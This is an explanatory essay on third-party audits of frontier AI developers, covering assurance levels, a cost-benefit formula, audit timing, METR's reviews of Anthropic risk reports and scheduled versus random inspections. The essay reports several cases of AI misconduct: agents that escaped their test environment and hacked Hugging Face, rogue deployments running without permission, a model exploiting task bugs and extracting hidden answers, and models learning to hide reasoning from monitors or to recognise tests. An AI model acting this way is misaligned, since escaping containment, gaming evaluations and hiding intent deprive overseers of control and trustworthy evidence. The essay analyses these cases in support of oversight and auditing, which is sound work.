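# When third-party audits of AI developers work

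## What is a third-party audit of an AI developer, and what counts as an effective one?

In a third-party audit of an AI developer, an outside body uses the developer's non-public information to examine its systems, claims or practices, and then states a conclusion. The few companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, each test their own models, write their own safety rules and decide when a model is ready for use or sale. The non-public information includes most of the evidence behind those decisions, such as training records, versions of a model without its safeguards, incident logs and notes from meetings where managers approved a release.

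The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into two tasks. Auditors verify what a company claims about safety and security, and they compare its systems and practices with a standard, which may be the company's own policy, the law or good industry practice. Verification alone can be worth little, because a company might claim only that it thought about safety before releasing a system, and an auditor could confirm this without learning whether the system is safe. Brundage and colleagues also call for rigour and deep access. By that measure, they judged that full audits did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted a few early reviews as audits at the lowest level of their scale.

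Non-profits, government institutes and commercial firms all audit AI developers. The non-profits that come up most often are METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Apollo Research. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models. The government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Among commercial firms, the consultancy Accenture is to supply Anthropic with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer for weeks or months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four bodies for a similar role. An estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts the field at a few dozen organisations worldwide.

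### Evaluations, reviews, investigations and inspections

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. SecureBio, a non-profit that measures the biological capabilities of AI models, ran one on OpenAI's Astra before the public release. An audit may include evaluations, but a sound evaluation can still give people the wrong idea of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways of making it. Auditors may examine the flagship product but miss a riskier internal model. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. Components that pass tests individually may be unsafe in combination, for instance when engineers take a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat and build it into an agent that makes long chains of tool calls. And a well-guarded public service is weak evidence of how well the company guards the model's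 weights, the files that would let a thief run the model without safeguards.

A risk report is a developer's written case about the risks of its models. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) assessed the argument in that section with access to some non-public material. Such a review meets the definition of an audit, but a narrow one, because the developer chooses the question and most of the evidence.

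In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' conduct, and reported what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). This incident investigation also fits the definition of a third-party audit, although it covered only one episode, not the rest of the company's practices.

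Legal power sets government inspections apart. In the European Union, officials spot-check consumer products and can order a recall or impose a fine. The nearest equivalent in AI is the testing that the British and American institutes carry out before some releases, but developers take part voluntarily, so it is better described as evaluation by a public body.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Confidence in an auditor's conclusion should depend on what the auditor could see, for how long, and whether the company could have hidden something. Brundage and colleagues use these considerations to define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level measures confidence in the conclusion, not the company's performance, so an auditor could reach a high-assurance finding that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

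| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with its written reasoning visible and some safeguards off; a few internal documents and signed statements | Almost none: auditors largely take the company's word |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial view of the model's workings; samples of training logs; records of computing use; full safety documents; interviews across departments | Exposes carelessness and cherry-picked results, but assumes that the company is not actively deceiving |
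| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, including weights; any document, decision or relevant employee; continuous monitoring | Exposes most concealment, including large secret training runs, but not collusion or sabotaged monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; checks on the hardware; unannounced visits | Holds against a company that uses every opportunity to cheat, short of wholly new methods |

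The largest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2. At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no sign in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor also reruns a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of the release decision, asks staff how such decisions are made in practice, and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers are using. But the auditor still works from samples and would probably miss a system the company set out to hide. AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would rely on the other's good faith.

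They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. A company might count as one of these if, within the past year, it produced a system less than three months behind the best at the time. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by early to mid-2026, AAL-3 was "very difficult" and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for higher levels.

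Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that would carry out the audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. The levels also combine duration, access and method in ways that actual engagements don't always match. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI in their own work. That breadth suggests AAL-2, but the assessment covered only one month and much of the information came from the companies themselves, which is closer to AAL-1. The scale is more useful as a list of questions to ask about an audit than as a label for it.

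### Four things an audit can achieve

The most obvious benefit of an audit is finding problems that the developer did not know about. Outside auditors may have methods and expertise that the internal team lacks, and they have less incentive to reach the conclusion that lets a release go ahead. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes two ways they help. They can repeat the developer's tests to find scoring errors or results that change with the wording of a prompt, which is most useful when a model scored just under a danger threshold. They can also use their own methods to look for failures that the developer never considered.

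Finding a safety problem does no good until somebody acts on it. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British and American institutes revealed safety issues, which developers then chose to fix before release. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, an early statement of the organisation's aims, concedes that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them to improve safety reliably.

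An audit may also affect a company's behavior before it begins. A company that expects outsiders to read its records has a reason to keep better ones and to install safeguards earlier. Apollo Research suggests that the mere existence of auditors may raise safety slightly. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture for AI developers because neither Apollo Research nor Brundage and colleagues measure the effect. The effect also depends on the company believing that an audit will happen and that a bad result will have consequences for it.

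Finally, auditors can tell outsiders something they could not otherwise know and would have no reason to believe if the company said it. Customers, insurers, investors and legislators all make decisions that depend on the safety of systems they cannot inspect. METR concluded from its pilot with the four developers that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to stop. The public could not have worked that out from the products on sale. The risk is that readers infer too much from such a statement. Accountants have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud when the auditors promised much less. Apollo Research lists false confidence among the risks of AI auditing for similar reasons.

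An audit is effective if it achieves at least one of these results and the benefits outweigh the downsides. It can achieve one without another. For example, a confidential audit may lead to repairs without informing anyone outside the developer. When METR reviewed the Anthropic report, it found no hidden danger in the model, but it told readers that the published evidence was not enough to support the conclusion drawn from it.

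### A formula for the value of an audit

For the discovery and correction of problems, a simple piece of bookkeeping makes it easier to see what goes wrong when an audit comes at a bad time:

value = p × a × r × h − c

p is the chance that a serious unknown problem exists, so a danger the company already knows about adds nothing to it, however grave. OpenAI's testing arrangements had such a problem in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models under reduced safeguards, chiefly a highly capable model for internal research only, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. An auditor choosing where to look would assign a higher p to that set-up than to a minor update of a weaker product.

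The chance that the auditor finds the problem with the access given is *a*. Too little time can lower *a*. NPR reports that OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra but SecureBio received four, and that under a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit. Nobody knows how much this lowered its chance of finding something, but *a* is zero for any question the testers drop. Access matters as much as time. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators tracing an incident to its causes to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

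The next quantity, r, is the chance that the developer acts in time. METR told Anthropic that a staff survey in its risk report was too small and too coarse to support the conclusion, and that the summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR then wrote a second review on the expectation that Anthropic would revise the public text. So r was high for this fix, but rewriting a few paragraphs takes a company little effort, and its willingness to do so is very weak evidence of whether it would postpone a profitable model on an auditor's advice.

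The harm avoided is h. In the July incident, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. An auditor who had found the gap in the isolation controls in June, and persuaded OpenAI to close it, could have prevented all of this harm. The investigators who arrived afterwards may have learned far more than a June auditor would have, but they could only help prevent a repetition, so the harm already done did not count towards h.

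Cost, c, includes the auditor's fees, the developer's staff time, the risk that secrets leak, and the delay to a release. If a company must hold back a finished model for twenty business days (four calendar weeks) while a rival sells its own, the delay may cost it far more than the audit itself.

As an invented example, suppose p is 0.2, a is 0.3, r is 0.5 and the harm would amount to $100 million. The product is $3 million, and subtracting an audit cost of $500,000 leaves a value of $2.5 million. Because the four terms are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the product zero, so even perfect access has no benefit if the developer will not act. If a more thorough audit with deeper access costs an extra $500,000, it pays for itself once it raises a by more than 500,000 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 × 100,000,000), or five percentage points. If the harm were $10 million, a would have to rise by more than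 fifty points, and the cheaper audit would almost certainly be the better choice.

This formula is an aid to thought, not an estimate. There are no measured values of p, a or r for any AI developer, and the terms are not independent. A company in a hurry may make more mistakes, grant less access and ignore more advice. The formula also leaves out deterrence, public information and false reassurance. If the prospect of an audit makes a developer more careful, p falls, and the formula gives the audit a lower value even though it worked. Public information can be valuable even where r is zero, since customers and governments can act on a warning that the developer ignores. False reassurance can make a careless audit worse than none.

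### Three timelines

An audit can be early or late on three timelines. One is the model's life, from training plans through internal deployment (the developer's use of the model in its own work) to public release and later updates. An audit's timing here most directly affects h, because only harm that has not yet happened can be avoided, and a, because there may be little to test before training and little time to test before a launch.

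The company also has its own cycle. Even for the same model, r and c can be quite different when the company is rewriting its safety rules after an incident, a warning or a new law than when it is racing a competitor to market.

Law and standards develop more slowly. At the time of NPR's report, no law required outside evaluation of these models, and the EU's AI Act only recommended it to large developers. Six technology companies had voluntarily promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Without agreed audit standards, the auditor and the developer have to decide between themselves what counts as a failure, and a developer that dislikes the findings can still decline to act on them.

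An audit can be late on one of the three timelines and early on another. The investigators who came to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack arrived late in the life of the models involved, since the damage was done. They arrived early in the company's response, while OpenAI could still use their findings to change its controls, and even earlier relative to the law.

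## At which point in a model's life does outside review do most good?

Auditors who review a model early can influence it more but have less evidence to examine. Before training, the company can still change everything about the model, but there is no model to test. Months after release, auditors have plenty of evidence, but much of the harm an audit could have prevented may already have happened. In the formula, a (the chance of finding a problem) tends to rise over time while h (the harm still avoidable) falls. The best time for an audit also depends on the danger. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, AI agents can sabotage a company's work once staff start using them, and most criminals cannot use a model until its public release.

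### What auditors can see and change at each stage

Before training begins, auditors can review the plan for it, including the data, the computing power, the rewards that will shape the model and the security for its weights. During training, they can also test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. Changes are easiest to make early, when a company can drop a batch of data or rewrite a reward before the model has learned from it.

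METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came after Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 had finished training, too late to change how they were trained. During the review, METR asked whether training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on reading that text, and a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may simply learn to stop writing them down. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. By then, the company could only correct its report and plan differently for later models.

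METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, describes a similar case. Anthropic had scanned its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards, for any that might reward seeking power. The scan failed to run on 4% of them. Anthropic did a basic human review to check that these looked no more worrying than the rest, which largely reassured METR. But an auditor present during training could have asked Anthropic to set the unscanned environments aside until the scan worked.

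Early review has its own problems. A training plan doesn't show what a model will be able to do, and a result from a checkpoint may no longer hold for the finished model. For example, Anthropic told METR that it had seen a "deceptive AI" persona in early snapshots and had then taken steps against it. Training plans also contain the secrets that developers most want to keep. Anthropic's redactions in the pilot covered its data filtering, its training methods and the differences between model generations. Even so, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Opus 4, and OpenAI has more recently arranged outside assessments of training runs.

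After training, a company can use a model internally long before the public gets it. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and made them generally available in June, according to a reply to a critic by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Auditors who start before internal deployment can test the finished model and review what its agents will be allowed to access and who will monitor them, while the company can still change all of this fairly easily. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR recommended that Anthropic raise its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. Advice like this is most useful before the agents start work. The July attack on Hugging Face, which mainly involved an OpenAI model for internal research only, shows how much can go wrong inside a company without any release.

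Internal deployment may have no clear starting date, which makes a review hard to time. Staff can try out a checkpoint while training continues and give it more permissions week by week. A compulsory review at this point would also hold up the company's own research, so developers would probably resist it more than a review before a launch.

Just before public release, auditors can test the version that customers will get. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version of it, and access to its raw chain of thought (METR, 2026). At this stage a company can strengthen its filters, limit who gets the model or postpone the launch. It can't retrain the model without a long delay, so a fault that calls for retraining is likely to get only a superficial fix.

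The main problem is haste, because a launch date may not leave auditors enough time to resolve confusing results. METR got such a result when it measured Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Sol exploited bugs or broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement therefore depended heavily on how METR scored such runs.

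After release, auditors can study how people actually use the model, using incident records and outside researchers' work. They can also check whether safeguards kept running. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. A test before release can't establish that a filter will still be working months later. The company can then fix the filter, restrict the model or withdraw it from its own servers. However, it can't recall weights that it has published or lost, and withdrawal becomes more expensive as customers depend more on the model.

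Finally, auditors can come at fixed intervals, regardless of the company's release schedule. METR used a fixed window, from February 16 to March 16, 2026, for its pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These auditors can examine unreleased models and the company's practices, and on a second visit they can check whether it kept its promises. But their conclusions go out of date. The Hugging Face attack came about four months after METR's window closed, and the assessment could not cover any changes OpenAI had made to its models and controls in between.

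### Greenblatt's case against tying requirements to releases

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, has argued that lawmakers should not attach safety requirements to model releases. He was writing about when companies should have to disclose information, but he noted that the same question arises for other safety requirements and for voluntary norms. Most of his argument also applies to audits.

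He grants that release is the convenient choice. Companies already test their models before launch and publish a model card, a document that describes the model and the test results, so a new requirement is easy to add. But launches are already complicated and rushed. If one more item can block a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time, almost regardless of quality, and safety researchers will use their time poorly. An audit puts outsiders under the same pressure, as SecureBio's loss of a day with Astra suggests.

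Greenblatt also thinks that most of the risk from AI probably comes from internal deployment. By the time a model reaches the public, the company has very likely been using it for a while, and a thief could already have taken it. A rule tied to release may also mislead people about where the danger is, and even those who know that internal use is risky may start to act as if only the launch mattered. Safety rules can also put too much weight on release. One complaint Amodei was answering was that a newer Anthropic framework, which supplements its main one, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. thezvi reports that Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility.

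Some models are released very late or never. Greenblatt thinks this matters most if a company's internal models are more than a year ahead of its products, measured at the 2025 rate of progress, or if its engineers now mostly manage teams of AI agents. Anthropic provides some evidence that reviewing models only at release would miss important ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, and attributes the faster research that METR found at the company to unreleased models. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could believe that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models rule out that reading. An auditor who properly tested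 every release but saw nothing else could therefore have misjudged the trend.

Greenblatt would prefer companies to report every quarter or, failing that, within a set period after each release, such as a month. He would also require the next quarterly report to cover any secret model that a company has used internally for longer than a set time and that is clearly more capable than anything on sale. To limit the burden, the rule could apply only above some level of capability, and the company could delay publication by a few months.

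Although Greenblatt locates the danger in internal deployment, for now he opposes requiring a review before it. He argues that the rush would be worse, the rules would be more complicated because training and deployment blend together, and companies would fight any duty to disclose unreleased models.

On a quarterly schedule, the report on a model may appear after the company has started using it. Greenblatt accepts this, provided that results from one model are reasonable evidence about the next. This requires progress to be fairly slow and continuous, and safeguards to be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training within the next several months, ideally six. He points out that the second version of Anthropic's safety framework already worked this way. It based a model's security requirements on evaluations that Anthropic only had to run before release, although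 a thief could have stolen the model as soon as training ended.

Some arithmetic makes the effect of faster progress clearer. Suppose auditors examine a company's models every T months and take L months to publish their conclusions. Just before each new set of conclusions appears, the latest published set describes models that are T + L months old. Let B be the safety buffer, in months of progress at the pace the company planned for, and let g be the actual pace divided by the planned one. The buffer is large enough only if

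g × (T + L) ≤ B

With quarterly audits, one month to publish and a six-month buffer, the left side is four months and the condition holds. If progress doubles in speed, the left side becomes eight months, which exceeds the buffer. The auditors would then have to cut T + L to three months, perhaps by auditing every two months and publishing within one. Greenblatt also concludes, without using the formula, that if progress became much faster, the buffer would no longer be feasible and companies would have to report more often.

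Anthropic's actual schedule was much slower than the one in this example. Its first two general risk reports came out in February and August 2026, and METR published its review of the August section on automated research in November. That makes T six months and L almost four, so the sum is nearly ten months even at the planned pace. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express. Benchmark scores do not measure danger, so multiplying the two figures would not measure it either. But the figures do suggest that a half-yearly report with a slow review leaves too long a gap.

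### A check that can stop a release

Greenblatt was concerned with disclosure, which can do some good even if the company changes nothing. An audit meant to prevent harm needs a moment when the company must either act on the findings or openly refuse to, and a pending release provides one. If the company needs the auditor's approval to release a model, the auditor can make it answer awkward questions, so r (the chance that the company acts in time) should be higher than at a routine quarterly visit. Releases are also public, so outsiders can see whether one took place before the audit was complete, whereas they usually don't know when staff began using an internal model.

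Most of the danger of misuse by outsiders begins at release. Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed general release of its Mythos-class models until June to put stronger cyber safeguards in place, and that until then it offered the models only to a limited set of partners for defensive work. By his account, many companies used those months to secure their systems. He was defending Anthropic's record, so he had reason to describe the delay generously. But if he is even roughly right, waiting four months between having a model and selling it can prevent real harm. The same month, he argued in an essay that governments should have the power to block releases.

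No independent auditor could have imposed that delay. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that organisations like METR still depend on company policies for access. A pre-release test by METR is therefore closer to advice than to a condition of release, and the case for release checks depends mostly on powers that auditors don't have.

A reader of Greenblatt's argument raised another objection: if a company must complete a risk assessment before releasing a model, it may keep its best model secret and use it to build the next one. The reader feared that this would make a secret intelligence explosion more likely, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster without anyone outside the company knowing.

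This incentive is probably weak for most models, because a company would lose far more by never selling a model than by waiting a few weeks for auditors. It would be strongest for a model that is worth more to its owner for doing research than as a product, and secrecy would also be most worrying for such a model. A check on releases therefore needs to be combined with something like Greenblatt's rule for unreleased models, so that a company gains little by keeping a model in-house.

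Another reader suggested auditing the organisation instead of the model, to check whether the company has adequate policies on when to test and what to disclose, and whether it follows them. Anthropic had already gone through an ISO audit of its management system, which the reader thought was the right type of audit, although it did not cover the matters of most concern. Organisational audits don't depend on a launch date. They also suit slow work, such as interviews and reading training records, which auditors could finish well before a release. At release, auditors could then do a short check that the model is the one they reviewed, that the safeguards are on, and that nothing has changed that would alter their conclusion. Greenblatt expects most new requirements to end up in the release cycle, and he isn't certain that this would be a mistake, since any other arrangement may be too hard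 to establish.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic, from pilot to early warning

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and one pre-release test of an Anthropic model. There is no public sign that any of them delayed a release or changed a training run. This is unsurprising for the five reviews, because the models were already in use when METR finished them.

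Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 in August. METR formally began the pilot review on August 20 and published it on October 28. Anthropic had argued that the two models carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions by the AI itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the company's tests and some of the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability the tests were meant to measure. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistency with the answers.

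METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might do simple misaligned reasoning without putting it into words that a monitor could read. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, after Anthropic revised its text to address many of the objections, including the passages on the chain of thought. Anthropic also suggested steps to reduce that kind of training pressure in future models, which METR called promising. Of all the reviews, this one came closest to having a known effect on training, though it is unclear how much METR influenced the proposed steps.

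The review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report was much faster. Anthropic released the model in early February 2026 and sent METR a draft of the report on February 11. METR returned a draft review on February 25, Anthropic sent a revised report on March 3, and METR submitted its updated review for Anthropic's publication check the next day. By then, METR had seen the five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public version, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen questions.

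METR again agreed with the conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again doubted parts of the argument. One doubt was about evaluation awareness. If a model can tell that a scenario is a test, good behavior in the test is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could *not* do. The company relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

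METR (2026) published both versions of this review and recommends the one covering the February 11 draft, because that is the report as METR first received it. Comparing the two versions shows what Anthropic fixed. METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from the second version. In one of the significant issues, METR had asked Anthropic to state more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, ideally in a testable form. Most of the remaining significant issues called for new experiments, such as direct measurements of how well the model can reason without leaving a readable trace, and these are much harder for a company to complete in three weeks than revisions to its argument.

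METR learned some things that never appeared in the public report. Anthropic had published a worrying score for Opus 4.6 on a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

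METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities. An auditor judging the same report before the release would therefore have had to be less sure. METR's May 8 review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's February report came about three months after the model's release. METR (2026) wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since release, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. The corrections METR expected from Anthropic would come too late to affect the release.

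Public use of a model provides better evidence on some questions than on others. If a model could do a researcher's whole job, thousands of customers would have a reason to find out and some would surely say so, so a lack of such reports is evidence that it can't. A lack of reports is weaker evidence against sabotage, because a model that misbehaved rarely and hid it would also produce few reports. If a model is never released, auditors have no public record to use.

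METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access through an API, the interface that software developers use. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Its tasks included a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Diario TI's *Anthropic presenta Claude Opus 5.5* reports that METR found moderate gains over Claude Fable 5.1 without a sudden jump, saw weaknesses in long tasks that a human specialist would probably avoid, and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

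Anthropic released the model on September 22, the day METR's summary appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development because of AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. A reader could easily take "consistent with" for an auditor's confirmation, but METR had stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

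Six weeks later, after spending eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that development there was going roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The two results are compatible, because ten days with Opus 5.5 could reveal a good deal about that model, but the speed of Anthropic's research depended on other models that the company had not released.

The reviews of the August 2026 risk report cover models as they stood on July 15. Anthropic published the report on August 14, and thezvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so. METR's first review, on misalignment, appeared on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section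 in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

For its review of the automated R&D section of Anthropic's Risk Report, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold at the time. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that thezvi quotes, writing that from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

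An early-warning threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare before the danger is serious. METR's finding came sixteen weeks after the date it described. By then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 and finished training at least two more internal models. Auditors with the same access in July could have raised the question while Anthropic was still deciding how to use the models they were reviewing.

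## Should audits be scheduled, random or continuous?

A scheduled audit gives the company time to gather logs, free up staff and arrange secure access. The company can also finish overdue reviews and switch a neglected safeguard back on before the auditor arrives, and once the auditor leaves, it knows that nobody will look again for months. A random audit shows more of the company's ordinary conduct, and because one could come on any day, the company has as much reason to behave well just after an audit as just before one. But the auditor may spend the first days waiting for a laptop, or for the one engineer who understands the monitoring system. A company can avoid choosing between the two by having continuous audits, in which auditors stay all year, but this costs both sides more.

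### The same four audits on known and unknown dates

Suppose a developer saves $100,000 a month by leaving the alerts from its monitoring system unread. If an auditor finds them unread, the resulting public report costs the developer $500,000. The developer cares only about money and can assign staff to the alerts, or remove them, at the start of any month. The auditor visits four times a year and sees only what happens in the month of the visit.

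If the visits are scheduled for March, June, September and December, the developer has staff read the alerts only in those four months. This saves it $800,000 a year with no risk of the penalty, so raising the penalty would change nothing.

Now suppose that the auditor has a one-in-three chance of visiting each month, which still averages four visits a year. Leaving the alerts unread for a month saves the developer $100,000 but carries an expected penalty of about $167,000, so the developer has them read all year. Any penalty above $300,000 would have the same effect.

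The auditor has to decide at random each month whether to visit. If it randomly chose four months in January, the developer could count the visits and, after the fourth, would know that no more were coming until the next year. Monthly draws make the auditor's workload irregular, with perhaps two visits one year and six the next.

The result changes if the auditor can read complete records and discover any neglect of the alerts since the last visit. With known quarterly dates, the developer can save at most $300,000 before a visit that is certain to expose it. With random draws, a developer that starts to neglect the alerts goes three months on average before a visit, so it also expects to save $300,000.

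| What the auditor can see | Four known dates | One-in-three chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| Only the month of the visit | Neglect in eight months, whatever the penalty | No neglect if the penalty exceeds $300,000 |
| Everything since the last visit | No neglect if the penalty exceeds $300,000 | No neglect if the penalty exceeds $300,000 |

In this example, a surprise audit is useful only because the evidence of neglect disappears. An auditor with reliable records may as well schedule the visit so that the engineers are ready.

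### Incentives favour random dates, information favours fixed ones

Economists have studied the problem with fewer simplifications. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality is either high or low and whose income depends on its reputation. From time to time the firm's quality is reset, and it is more likely to be high if the firm is making more effort at that moment, though even full effort sometimes results in low quality. An inspection costs the regulator a fixed sum and publicly reveals the firm's current quality without error. The regulator cannot impose fines, commits to its inspection policy in advance, and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

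The firm makes that effort if the next inspection is always near enough to matter. In the model, this means that at every moment

average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q, where q = k(r + λ)/λ

T is the time until the next inspection, r is the interest rate, λ is how often quality comes up for renewal, and k is the cost of effort compared with what a good reputation earns. A distant inspection has less effect because later income is worth less and the quality the firm achieves today may be gone by then.

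If inspection dates are fixed, the longest gap that still gives the firm enough reason to make an effort is ln(1/q)/(r + λ). If they are random, the regulator needs an inspection rate of (r + λ)q/(1 − q). For illustration, suppose r is 10% a year, λ is one renewal a year and k is 0.5, which makes q 0.55. Fixed inspections must then take place every six and a half months, or 1.84 times a year, while random ones must average 1.34 a year, 27% fewer. Fixed dates require more inspections because the firm's incentive is just strong enough right after an inspection but stronger than necessary right before the next. Random inspections keep the incentive at the required strength all the time because the chance of inspection is constant.

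The regulator may also need to know the firm's quality to make its own decisions. Random dates are then a drawback because one inspection may closely follow another, when the regulator still knows most of what it learned and would learn little more. It does better to wait until its knowledge is out of date. Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates are best when information is the main purpose and the firm needs little pressure to maintain quality, for instance because it cares about quality itself. They cite aircraft safety checks as inspections that mainly serve to find hazards, and restaurant hygiene inspections as ones where an owner who knew the date could clean up just for the visit.

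When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the firm is exempt for a set period, whose length may depend on how well it did. When that period ends, the regulator inspects with some probability. If it doesn't, the firm faces a constant chance of inspection from then on.

### Upkeep and new work

The model leaves out accidents, and neglecting a safeguard can cause one before any auditor arrives. Suppose each month of neglect brings a 20% chance of an accident that shuts the project down, and an auditor can detect past neglect. If the audit is fixed for three months' time, the chance that a project neglecting the safeguard is still running when the auditor arrives is 0.8³, or 51%. With a one-in-three chance of an audit each month, the average wait is still three months but the probability rises to 57%, which makes the random audit the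 stronger deterrent. The probability rises because the possibility of an early visit increases it more than the possibility of a late one reduces it.

When a project ends once it succeeds, an audit on a fixed date deters shirking as well as one on a random date, and costs less on average. Suppose an honest team has a 20% chance each month of finishing a new monitoring tool, while a team that shirks never finishes. Either kind of audit will always reach the shirkers. The auditor pays only for visits to teams still at work, so it has a 51% chance of paying to visit an honest team if the date is fixed and a 57% chance if it is random.

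Random checks suit an AI developer's upkeep work, such as reading alerts and keeping agents inside their sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them). When a company has promised to build something, such as wider monitoring of its coding agents, a fixed date for checking progress is more suitable.

### Can an auditor be trusted to make random visits?

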